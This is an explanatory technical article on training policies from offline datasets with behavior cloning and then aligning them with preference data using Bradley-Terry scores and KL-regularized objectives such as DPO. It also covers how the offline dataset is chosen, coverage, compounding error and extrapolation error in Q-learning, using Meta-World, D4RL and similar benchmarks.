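# Training policies from offline datasets before aligning them to preferences

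## Policies, offline datasets and preference sets

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, chooses what to do next. Engineers often train a policy in two stages. They first fit it to an offline dataset, a fixed collection of recorded behavior that the learner cannot add to. In the second stage, called alignment, they adjust the policy to a much smaller set of judgments, in each of which a person or a program has compared two stretches of behavior and picked the better one. Developers of language models popularized this approach, and robotics researchers have since adopted it, mostly in simulation.

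### A robot and a drawer

In Drawer Open, a task from the simulated manipulation benchmark Meta-World, a robot arm has to open a drawer. The state, s, describes the scene at one moment, including the positions of the gripper and the handle. The action, a, is a motor command, such as moving the gripper slightly left and closing its fingers. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the simulator produces the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A whole run of states and actions is a trajectory, or episode.

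To say what counts as success, a designer can attach a reward to each step, say 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the size of the discount factor's effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so opening the drawer quickly is only slightly better than opening it slowly. At γ = 0, only the last pull earns any credit. At γ = 1, if the episode has no time limit, moving away from the handle is worth as much as moving toward it, because the arm can always come back and open the drawer later.

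Three quantities are defined in terms of the return. The value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows the policy from state s. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the gripper is beside the drawer handle, and the policy hooks the handle half the time and bumps the drawer front the other half. If the Q-values of these actions are 0.8 and 0.4, then V is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. The advantage is often more useful because it compares actions within one state, regardless of how good that state is.

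### The two datasets and the recipe

Each record in the offline dataset, D, contains a state, the action taken there and the next state. The dataset may also contain rewards, but in the setting that matters most here it is reward-free. The behavior policy is whatever produced the records, and it may be a mixture of many people or programs of uneven skill. The preference set, D_pref, contains pairs of segments, which are short stretches of states and actions, and a label for each pair showing which segment is preferred.

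D_pref is often built from D. For *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) used 2,500 recorded episodes of 250 steps for each of six Meta-World tasks. They cut random 64-step segments from these episodes and had a program label pairs of segments. The episodes came from *Contrastive Preference Learning*, for which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) deliberately stopped training the behavior policies at a success rate of about 50%. Roughly half of the recorded attempts at the drawer task are therefore failures, and D does not mark which ones.

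With the two sets in hand, the recipe is short:

1. Fit a policy to D.
2. Freeze a copy of it as the reference policy, π_ref.
3. Adjust the policy to D_pref while holding it close to π_ref.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, distinguishes offline learning from online and off-policy learning. In online learning, the policy repeatedly acts and is updated from that fresh experience. Off-policy learning also reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy, stored in a buffer that keeps growing. In offline learning, someone collects the dataset once and the policy never interacts with the environment until training is over, so the learner cannot try a doubtful action to see what happens. Off-policy algorithms can run on a fixed dataset, but Levine and colleagues warn that they often don't work well there, chiefly because of distribution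 shift, the difference between the situations in the data and those the trained policy encounters.

### Behavior cloning

The simplest way to do step 1 is behavior cloning, which treats the recorded actions as correct answers and trains the policy to predict them. It maximizes the average of log π(a|s) over the state-action pairs in D.

This is maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows why the full problem becomes much simpler. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment do not depend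 on the policy, so they are constants, and the learner only has to maximize the log-probabilities of the actions, without a model of how drawers move.

With a small number of states, the best clone can be found by counting. If the records pass through some state 100 times, and the arm hooked the handle in 70 of them and bumped the drawer front in 30, the best clone hooks the handle with probability 0.7 and bumps the drawer front with probability 0.3. For continuous motor commands, a squared-error version penalizes the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that this version generally worked better in practice.

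The counting example also shows the limit of the method. The clone copies the 30 bumps as faithfully as the 70 good grasps, because it learns only which actions are common. D_pref supplies the missing information about which actions are good.

### From comparisons to scores

A label such as "the left clip is better" is not a number that a training algorithm can maximize. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each segment has a hidden score R and that the chance of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is

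P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, because only the difference matters. Comparisons can therefore show the gaps between scores but not their absolute level, as with chess ratings. Fitting the scores means choosing a scoring function that makes the recorded labels most probable.

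*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scores a segment by summing its rewards. It also assumes that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. That correction would lower the probability from 0.88 to about 0.84.

Summed reward is a questionable account of what people judge. An example from Hejna and colleagues carries over to the drawer. Suppose the reward is 1 when the drawer opens and 0 otherwise, and compare a clip in which the gripper approaches the handle with one in which it drifts away. The drawer opens in neither clip, so both sums are 0 and the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, though hardly any labeler would choose at random. Following earlier work by Knox and colleagues, Hejna and colleagues replace the summed rewards with summed advantages,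 measured against the best possible policy, which separate the two clips. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same and only the meaning of R changes. For a sparse reward like this one, the advantage account seems clearly better.

### Staying close to the reference

Step 3 needs a measure of "close". The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = the average of log(p/q), over outcomes drawn from p.

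The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. If the reference policy π_ref hooks the handle with probability 0.9 and bumps the drawer with probability 0.1, while the new policy π does each half the time, then KL(π‖π_ref) is about 0.51 and KL(π_ref‖π) is about 0.37. KL(π‖π_ref) heavily penalizes the new policy for doing things the reference almost never does, while KL(π_ref‖π) penalizes it for giving up things the reference does often.

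Most later methods start from an objective that combines reward with closeness to a reference policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state it for language models as maximizing the expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. They include the penalty because a reward function learned from comparisons is accurate only near the behavior it was fitted on, and because without the penalty a model tends to collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

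This objective has an exact solution:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines. Put the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the whole objective becomes −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side, plus β log Z(s). The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide, so the best π is that distribution. *FestDPO* (2026) still begins from the same result and calls it the "reward-tilted distribution", which describes it well: take the reference and tilt it toward reward.

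To illustrate the tilt, suppose the reference policy hooks the handle 20% of the time, for a reward of 3, and bumps the drawer the other 80%, for a reward of 1.

| β | Probability of hooking the handle |
|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |

Because the reference probability is a multiplier, an action with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero whatever its reward. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore states the result for references that give every output some probability. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, but a very small probability is nearly as bad. An action with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 14β higher to become as likely as one that the reference nearly always takes. So the alignment stage mostly reweights what the first stage learned, and a skill missing from D is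 very hard to add with preferences.

The formula treats the choice as a single decision, which suits a language model that gives one answer and receives one score. In a task with many steps, an action also affects what happens later, so a long-run quantity such as the advantage must replace r. The formula also applies only when the KL divergence is KL(π‖π_ref). Shan and colleagues use the reverse order, KL(π_ref‖π), which has different consequences for robot policies.

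Computing the policy directly from the formula would require summing over every possible output to get Z(s). Methods instead either approximate the solution with reinforcement learning or rearrange the equation so that Z(s) cancels, which is the idea behind direct preference optimization.

### Why split the work

The main reason to train in two stages is that preference judgments require human attention, while robots and simulators can record behavior for hours and the internet is full of text. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, so 700 comparisons would take an hour or less. The 2,500 episodes for one Meta-World task contain 625,000 steps, and a person who spent 3 seconds on each would need more than 500 hours. It makes sense to use the recorded data to train the robot arm to move, and to save the labels for training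 it to move the way people want.

Comparisons can also be used to train policies for tasks that are too hard to demonstrate. Few people could control a simulated robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most can recognize a backflip when they see one. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do one from about an hour of feedback.

The argument is weaker in benchmarks than in real applications. When a program labels the pairs, as in the Meta-World experiments above, a label takes almost no effort to produce, and researchers keep D_pref small by choice. Those experiments can show how well a method works with few labels, but they provide little evidence about how people's labels would differ from the program's.

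### Where the pattern came from

Training policies from offline datasets is an older practice than aligning them to preferences. Levine and colleagues trace it to "batch reinforcement learning", with papers by Ernst and colleagues and by Riedmiller in 2005, when the problems and datasets were both small.

Preference learning for deep neural networks grew rapidly after Christiano and colleagues applied it to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. Their training was online. The clips came from the agent's ongoing practice, and people labeled less than 1% of it while the policy was still changing. A year later, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Ibarz and colleagues pretrained the agent on human demonstrations before preference learning began. This is an early form of the two-stage order.

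Training on an offline dataset before aligning to preferences became standard with language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on a broad sample of internet text. They fine-tuned it on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected rankings of model outputs for another 33,000 or so, and then trained it against a reward model fitted to those rankings, with a KL penalty toward the demonstration-trained model. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings. The labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

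Researchers then brought the pattern back to control. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues trained policies by behavior cloning and then fine-tuned them on preferences, describing the cloning step as common practice borrowed from language models. In 2024, Shan and colleagues made the two stages explicit for diffusion policies, which generate an action by removing noise step by step from a random starting point. They present the two-stage process as their own proposal, but given the earlier work, their contribution is better described as extending it to diffusion policies and using the reversed KL term.

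## Choosing the offline dataset

The alignment stage mostly reweights behavior the policy has already learned, so the offline dataset limits what alignment can produce. Whoever assembles the dataset has to decide whose behavior to record, how skilled and varied that behavior should be, when to stop each episode, and whether to log rewards.

### What a record contains

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical format, used by an open-source library for sharing offline datasets. Each episode is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, with flags that show whether it ended by termination or truncation. Termination means that the task itself ended, for instance because the robot fell over, while truncation means only that the recording stopped, usually at a time limit. The difference matters for any algorithm that estimates the value of a state from the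 estimated value of the next one. If a recording stops at step 250 with the gripper already hooked on the drawer handle, an algorithm that treats this as termination will count no future reward and give the state a low value, even though the robot only has to pull the drawer open.

Stopping rules also affect which behavior fills the dataset. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a grid world where recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, so the longest trajectories are the good ones. A cautious algorithm can then find the goal from episode length alone, even with wrong rewards. This is useful in practice, but it makes it harder to use the dataset to test whether an algorithm learns from rewards.

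The choice of sensors matters too. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a real robot arm to move a can into a bin. The arm succeeded in 73% of attempts with its wrist camera and 43% without it. In simulation, however, adding joint readings or the gripper's velocity to the inputs of policies that already had exact object positions cut their success rates by 49% to 88% in relative terms.

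Missing rewards are the easiest omission to repair, but whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions can't be changed after collection. If someone can write the reward as a function of state and action, a program can add it to old records, and one dataset can serve several tasks. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) relabeled recordings of a simulated two-legged robot for standing, walking and running.

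### Where the behavior comes from

The best-known datasets in *D4RL* (Fu et al., 2020) record simulated running robots. To make a "medium" set, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded the half-trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything the learner did on the way to that level. "Medium-expert" combines equal amounts of expert and weaker behavior.

People behave differently from trained policies, partly because they act on memory and habit as well as on what they currently see. To build the Robomimic datasets, Mandlekar and colleagues had people control robot arms remotely. One dataset for each task comes from a single experienced operator. Another comes from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. The researchers also generated datasets with a reinforcement learning algorithm, but only for the two easiest tasks, because the algorithm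 could not solve the others.

Yarats and colleagues built ExORL from data collected by agents that had no task. Some of the agents seek out states where a predictive model makes large errors, some try to visit as many different states as possible, some learn distinct skills, and one acts at random.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) varies the data while keeping the task the same. Its mazes come with up to three kinds of dataset. In "navigate", a noisy expert travels to one random goal after another. In "stitch", each trip covers at most four maze cells. In "explore", the robot picks a new random direction every ten steps, with heavy noise added. The robot-arm tasks have "play" datasets, in which a scripted expert handles objects in random order.

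The Meta-World rollouts from Hejna and colleagues suit preference learning because they are evenly split between successes and failures, which gives labelers differences to judge. The 50 Meta-World datasets in Minari come from scripted experts, so their rollouts would differ much less in quality.

| Dataset | Who acted | Size |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL medium | One half-trained policy | 1,000,000 steps per robot |
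| D4RL medium-replay | A policy throughout its training | About 101,000 to 201,000 steps per robot |
| D4RL medium-expert | An expert and a weaker policy | 2,000,000 steps per robot |
| Robomimic, proficient-human | One experienced operator | 200 demonstrations per task |
| Robomimic, multi-human | Six operators of mixed skill | 300 demonstrations per task |
| ExORL | Exploring agents with no task | 1,000,000 steps by default, up to 10,000,000 |
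| Meta-World rollouts | Policies with about 50% success | 2,500 episodes (625,000 steps) per task |
| OGBench | Noisy experts and random explorers | 85 datasets |

### What researchers use in 2026

According to Younis and colleagues, D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although its original files depend on unmaintained software. They regenerated it for Minari, which now hosts 338 datasets with 55 million steps, but the regenerated data are not identical to the original. Minari also has its own running-robot data, with stronger experts than D4RL's. A score of 100 there means a higher return, so its scores are not comparable with D4RL's.

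The other collections remain in use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) tests on 50 standard OGBench tasks, with rewards added for fixed goals. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses ExORL and D4RL. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests preference learning on Meta-World, the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite, and Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

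All of these are simulations. For physical robots, Younis and colleagues point to LeRobot, a library whose shared datasets contain video from several cameras and the robot's joint positions.

### Coverage

A dataset can be huge and still lack what a good policy needs. The usual formal test compares two distributions. The first, d\*(s,a), is the share of time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

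d\*(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the optimal policy is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The second distribution, μ(s,a), is the share of the dataset's records with that state and action. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C = max over all (s,a) of d\*(s,a) / μ(s,a).

If the optimal policy spends 2% of its time closing the gripper on the drawer handle, and 0.5% of the records show this, the ratio for that pair is 4. If no record shows it, the ratio is infinite. Li and colleagues assume that C is finite, and note that without this condition, no algorithm can match the optimal policy in the worst case.

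The definition does not require data on states that the optimal policy never visits. For example, the dataset need not show what happens when the arm hits the table, because d\* is zero there. This coverage is enough for a pessimistic learner, which gives low value to actions that the data do not support. The learner computes a lower bound on the value of each policy and picks the policy with the highest bound. The chosen policy's true value is at least its own bound, which is at least the optimal policy's bound. With enough data on everything the optimal policy does, the optimal policy's bound is close to its true value, so the chosen policy is nearly optimal even if the bounds for all other policies are arbitrarily loose.

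A finite C can still be far too large, as a small example shows.

### Ten choices

A robot arm might face a task with ten choices, each with a right and a wrong option, and earn one point for each right choice. It returns to the same resting position after every choice. If the behavior policy chooses correctly half the time, it gets all ten right in an average of one episode out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A dataset of 2,500 episodes will then contain about 2.4 complete successes on average, with a 9% chance of containing none.

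A policy cloned from the whole dataset reproduces the coin flips and succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Cloning only the complete successes would work perfectly here, if there are any, but two or three such episodes are very little data for training a neural network. About 27 episodes score nine points or more. Each choice is right ten times out of eleven in these episodes, so a policy cloned from them gets all ten right with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%.

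Joining pieces of different trajectories works much better. For every choice, the dataset has about 1,250 records of the right option and 1,250 of the wrong one, and the points distinguish them. A learner that compares the options at each choice can get all ten right, even if no recorded episode has all ten right. When the data have no rewards, preferences can replace the points. Under the tilting formula from the previous section, a reward gap of 4.6β at each choice raises the chance of picking the right option from 50% to 99%, and the chance of getting all ten right to about 90%.

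All this depends on the return to the resting position. Suppose instead that every mistake leaves a visible trace, such as an overturned cup. Only about five episodes reach the tenth choice with a clean table, and about 2.4 of them get it right. Trajectories with different histories no longer pass through the same states, so they can't be joined. Ignoring discounting, C is 2 in the first version and 1,024 in this one.

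*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) uses "filtering" to mean selecting good trajectories and "compositionality" to mean joining parts of them. It warns that filtering is hard when outcomes depend on chance, because lucky episodes look like good ones.

OGBench gives an idea of how well joining works in practice. These are the success rates, in percent, for a four-legged robot in the large maze:

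| Method | Navigate | Stitch | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning with goals | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Contrastive RL, which learns the value of the recorded behavior | 83 | 11 | 0 |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best behavior and sets subgoals | 91 | 67 | 4 |

Only the third method works well with short trips, and even its success rate in the giant maze drops from 65% with the navigate data to 2% with the stitch data. Some algorithms can join pieces, but it would be unwise to rely on this for long tasks.

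### Expert, mixed or exploratory data

Expert demonstrations suit behavior cloning. In one Robomimic task, a robot has to fit a square nut onto a rod. Mandlekar and colleagues found that a plain clone succeeded 59% of the time with 100 demonstrations from the better operators, and 47% after they added 100 from the worst. For a clone with a memory of earlier observations, adding the same demonstrations raised the success rate from 66% to 73%. So weak demonstrations may help a policy that can use earlier observations.

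Expert data are also scarce, and quantity can outweigh quality. D4RL includes human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen where the goal is to complete four subtasks. Fu and colleagues report that a policy cloned from 3,680 steps of complete demonstrations averaged 1.4 subtasks. A policy cloned from 136,950 steps averaged 1.9, although no trajectory in that larger set completed all four. For alignment, the more serious drawback of expert data is that a policy can learn little from preferences between segments that are all good.

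Mixed data suit the steps that learn from rewards or preferences. On HalfCheetah, one of D4RL's running robots, behavior cloning scored 36 on both the medium and medium-expert datasets, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic algorithm that uses the rewards, scored 44 on the medium dataset and 62 on the medium-expert dataset.

Mixed human data proved harder. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues made a simple test from 100 successful placements of a can and 100 deliberate throws outside the bin, all labeled with rewards. Plain cloning reached a 64% success rate and CQL only 6%, although one would expect the rewards to make the problem easy. Not every algorithm that uses rewards does this badly. In tests on Adroit's human demonstrations, Younis and colleagues found that AWAC, which gives more weight to actions with higher estimated advantages,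 beat plain cloning on three of four tasks, including pen-turning, where AWAC scored 77 and cloning 57.

Exploratory data work well for learning with rewards added later. Yarats and colleagues tested this with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm with no protection against distribution shift. Across four tasks for a two-legged robot, TD3 did 106% better on average with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had learned to stand. Replacing a quarter of a task-specific dataset with exploratory data gave nearly the full benefit on new tasks. Behavior cloning failed on the exploratory data because they contained no purposeful behavior to copy.

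Exploration also tends to miss the difficult regions. The policies for fast running stayed well below the optimum, and some exploring agents moved a robot arm into useless positions outside its workspace, so random actions produced better data. The explore column for OGBench's large maze is consistent with this. Li and colleagues add that broad coverage can make offline learning more sensitive to errors in the reward. This is a particular concern for alignment because a reward learned from a few hundred comparisons is bound to contain errors.

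For the standard method of cloning a policy and then aligning it to preferences, the best default therefore seems to be a mix of successful and failed attempts at the intended task. The clone can learn competent behavior from these attempts, and preference labels can distinguish the successes from the failures. Exploratory data make more sense when the first stage learns how the environment works instead of copying actions. For example, Yang and colleagues first use reward-free data to learn how states and actions tend to follow one another, then use preferences to select and refine a policy.

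## Why policies trained on fixed data fail in use

A policy can fit its offline dataset closely and still fail once it controls the robot, for two reasons that people often confuse. The policy's own mistakes may carry it into states that the dataset lacks (state shift), or the training algorithm may come to favor actions that the dataset lacks (action shift). Behavior cloning suffers mainly from state shift. Algorithms that learn Q-values can suffer from both, and action shift can make them fail on datasets where behavior cloning works well.

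### One mistake leads to another

Suppose that in every recording, the gripper approaches the drawer handle from straight ahead. A policy trained to imitate these recordings issues one slightly wrong command, and the gripper ends up a centimeter to the left, in a position that appears in none of the recordings. The policy has no example of what to do there, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and the gripper drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

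Suppose the clone picks the wrong action with probability ε in a state that the behavior policy visits, and an episode has a horizon of H steps. Each correct step earns one point. If a mistake lost only the point for that step, the expected loss would be εH. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, that is 1 point out of 100.

In the worst case, the clone never recovers and earns nothing after its first mistake. Up to that moment it has only been in states that the behavior policy also visits, so the error rate is still ε. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most tε, and adding this up over the episode gives

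loss ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH².

With the same numbers, εH² is 100 points, which is the entire score, so the bound is uninformative here. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the worst-case loss as an exact sum, which comes to about 37 points in this example. The quadratic growth is easier to see with a 0.1% error rate, where doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss, from 4.9 points to 18.8.

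### How many trajectories cloning needs

The error rate depends on the amount of data. Rajaraman and colleagues analyze a task with S states, a behavior policy that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, and a clone that copies this action wherever the data include it. The clone can make mistakes only in states that are missing from the data.

Suppose the behavior policy reaches a given state with probability p at a given step. The chance that T recorded trajectories all miss it is (1 − p)^T, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)^T to the clone's error rate. This product is largest when p is about 1/T, where it equals roughly 0.37/T. The recordings almost certainly include more common states, and much rarer ones add little error. With S states, the error rate is of order S/T, and the bound εH² becomes H²S/T.

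Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, state the general result, which also covers behavior policies that act at random. Up to constant factors, the clone's expected loss is at most

H²S · log T / T,

and for any learning method there is some task on which the expected loss is at least

min{H, H²S/T}.

The bounds match up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, a task twice as long needs about four times as many trajectories for the same loss, and no algorithm can avoid this. If a state is missing from the data, the learner has no information about what the behavior policy would do there or where each action leads.

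Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the lower bound holds even for a learner that spends the T episodes acting in the environment and asking an expert what to do. But they also give an algorithm whose loss grows with H^1.5 instead of H² when the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to actions.

### When the quadratic bound is loose

In many tasks, a policy can recover from a mistake. A robot arm that bumps the drawer front, for example, can back off and try again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) discusses a measure of this called recoverability, which is the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If this loss is small and the learner can ask the expert for the right action in the states it reaches, its total loss grows only linearly with H. An offline learner can't ask, so it benefits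 from being able to recover only if its data happen to include recoveries.

Foster and colleagues also prove that the loss can be linear in H even if the learner never queries an expert. They assume that the behavior policy is deterministic, that the learner trains by maximizing log-probability, and that one set of parameters serves every step of the episode, as in most neural network policies. A candidate policy that departs from the behavior policy at some point in 10% of episodes has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of matching 100 recorded episodes from start to finish, so the data will almost certainly rule it out. With N candidates and T recorded episodes, those that survive depart in at most about log N / T of episodes. Each such episode loses at most H points, so the total loss is at most of order H · log N / T.

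If the policy instead has a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates, N, multiplies with every step, so log N grows in proportion to H and the bound is quadratic again. The result does not contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because they allow a separate rule for each step.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with clones of a simulated two-legged walker and of an agent playing the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the episodes and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes were not worth more. The clones' losses did not grow with episode length, and in BeamRider they shrank slightly. However, the theory assumes that the candidate policies include the behavior policy. If the behavior policy acts at random, the loss can again grow quadratically with episode length, so the result is less reassuring for mixed data from people or half-trained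 policies.

When actions are continuous, a clone never reproduces a motor command exactly, so every step is slightly wrong. These small errors do little harm unless they grow. If the gripper's offset grew by 10% at each step, 1 millimeter would become 117 millimeters after 50 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some tasks the error in use exceeds the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system naturally damps disturbances.

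The proof compares two systems that can't be reliably distinguished from the demonstrations. Each has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly, and a smooth policy that imitates well makes one of the systems unstable. The result applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning because it depends on the form of the policy, not the training method.

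Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies, such as diffusion policies or policies that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid the exponential growth in error in the construction, and that cloning works if the expert data are spread out enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that committing to several actions prevents exponential growth in stable systems, and that adding noise during data collection can prevent it in less stable ones. The exponential result is also a worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a walker with continuous actions, and its clones showed no such growth. In practice, making a task longer can have anything from a negligible to a disastrous effect, and the training loss does not indicate which to expect.

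### Q-learning and actions nobody tried

Q-learning, the basis of many reinforcement learning algorithms, estimates the value of the best behavior instead of copying the recorded behavior. For each record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, it moves Q(s,a) toward the target

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

Such an update is called a backup, and training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. Everything in the target comes from the dataset except the next action, a′. The maximum runs over all possible actions, including out-of-distribution ones. A neural network produces estimates for those too, but the dataset contains nothing to check them against. Some of these estimates will be too high and some too low, and the maximum selects the ones that are too high. With continuous motor commands, algorithms usually train a policy network to find the action with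 the highest estimate, which has the same effect.

Suppose the next state has nine untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and the value estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the nine is on average about 1.49 too high, and it is above zero in 511 cases out of 512.

Backups then pass this error on. With γ = 0.9, the first backup gives the recorded action a bias of 0.9 × 1.485, or about 1.3. If the network generalizes from the recorded action to the untried ones, they inherit this bias, and their own errors come on top. The next target is too high by 0.9 × (1.3 + 1.485), or about 2.5. The bias is 8.7 after ten backups and 13.3 after fifty, and it settles where

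b = 0.9 × (b + 1.485),

which gives b ≈ 13.4. All of this comes from actions worth nothing.

The calculation assumes that all rewards are zero, that every state has nine untried actions, that these actions fully inherit the bias, and that each backup adds fresh errors of the same size to their estimates. If the actions did not inherit the bias, it would stay at 1.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, which is common in robot control, it would rise to about 147. If the errors grew with the estimates, the bias might have no limit. For example, with errors equal to 10% of the current estimate, each backup would multiply the bias by 0.9 × 1.1485, or about 1.03, so it would grow forever.

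Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) give the general form of this argument in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. The total error for a state and action is at most the new error from the latest update plus the discount factor γ times the largest possible error in the next state. Training keeps the new error small for recorded actions but never directly reduces the error for untried ones. Their grid-world example shows large errors spreading from poorly covered states to well-covered ones.

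The errors need not be random, and even perfect demonstrations can produce a bad policy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and constructed an example with two states and two actions. The best policy alternates between the states. It takes action 1 in the first, which earns 1 point, and action 0 in the second, which earns nothing but leads back to the first. The dataset contains only this loop, so a learner that judges each action by the most similar recorded states has one example of each action. With γ = 0.9, it values action 1 at 5.26 and action 0 at 4.74 in both states. It therefore always chooses action 1, even in the second state, where that action earns nothing.

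### The fixed-buffer experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters for neural networks. They used DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One DDPG agent collected the data, and a second learned from them without ever acting in the environment. They repeated this with five random seeds under three conditions:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy noise added to its actions, so that the data would be varied. The second agent then trained on everything the first had recorded.
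- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for 1 million steps on the same growing buffer, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent recorded 1 million steps of expert behavior for the second agent to learn from.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three conditions. The concurrent condition is the most informative, because a large gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The acting agent's value estimates were stable, while the second agent's diverged. In the imitation condition, the second agent had a million examples of expert behavior but soon abandoned that behavior for actions whose values it had overestimated.

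Results from the D4RL benchmark quantify this kind of failure. Fu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard off-policy algorithm, on fixed datasets and compared it with behavior cloning. On D4RL's scale, random actions score 0.

| Dataset | SAC trained offline | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 29.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.6 | 111.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | −4.3 | 36.1 |
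| HalfCheetah, random | 30.5 | 2.1 |

On the HalfCheetah medium data, SAC did worse than random actions. A lack of recorded states can't be the main explanation, because a behavior-cloned policy was able to learn from the same data. SAC beat the cloned policy only on data from an untrained policy, which included the results of many different actions.

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), challenges the view that standard algorithms need new data. They recreated the final-buffer condition and found that TD3, a successor to DDPG, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data. TD3 trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which limits overestimation.

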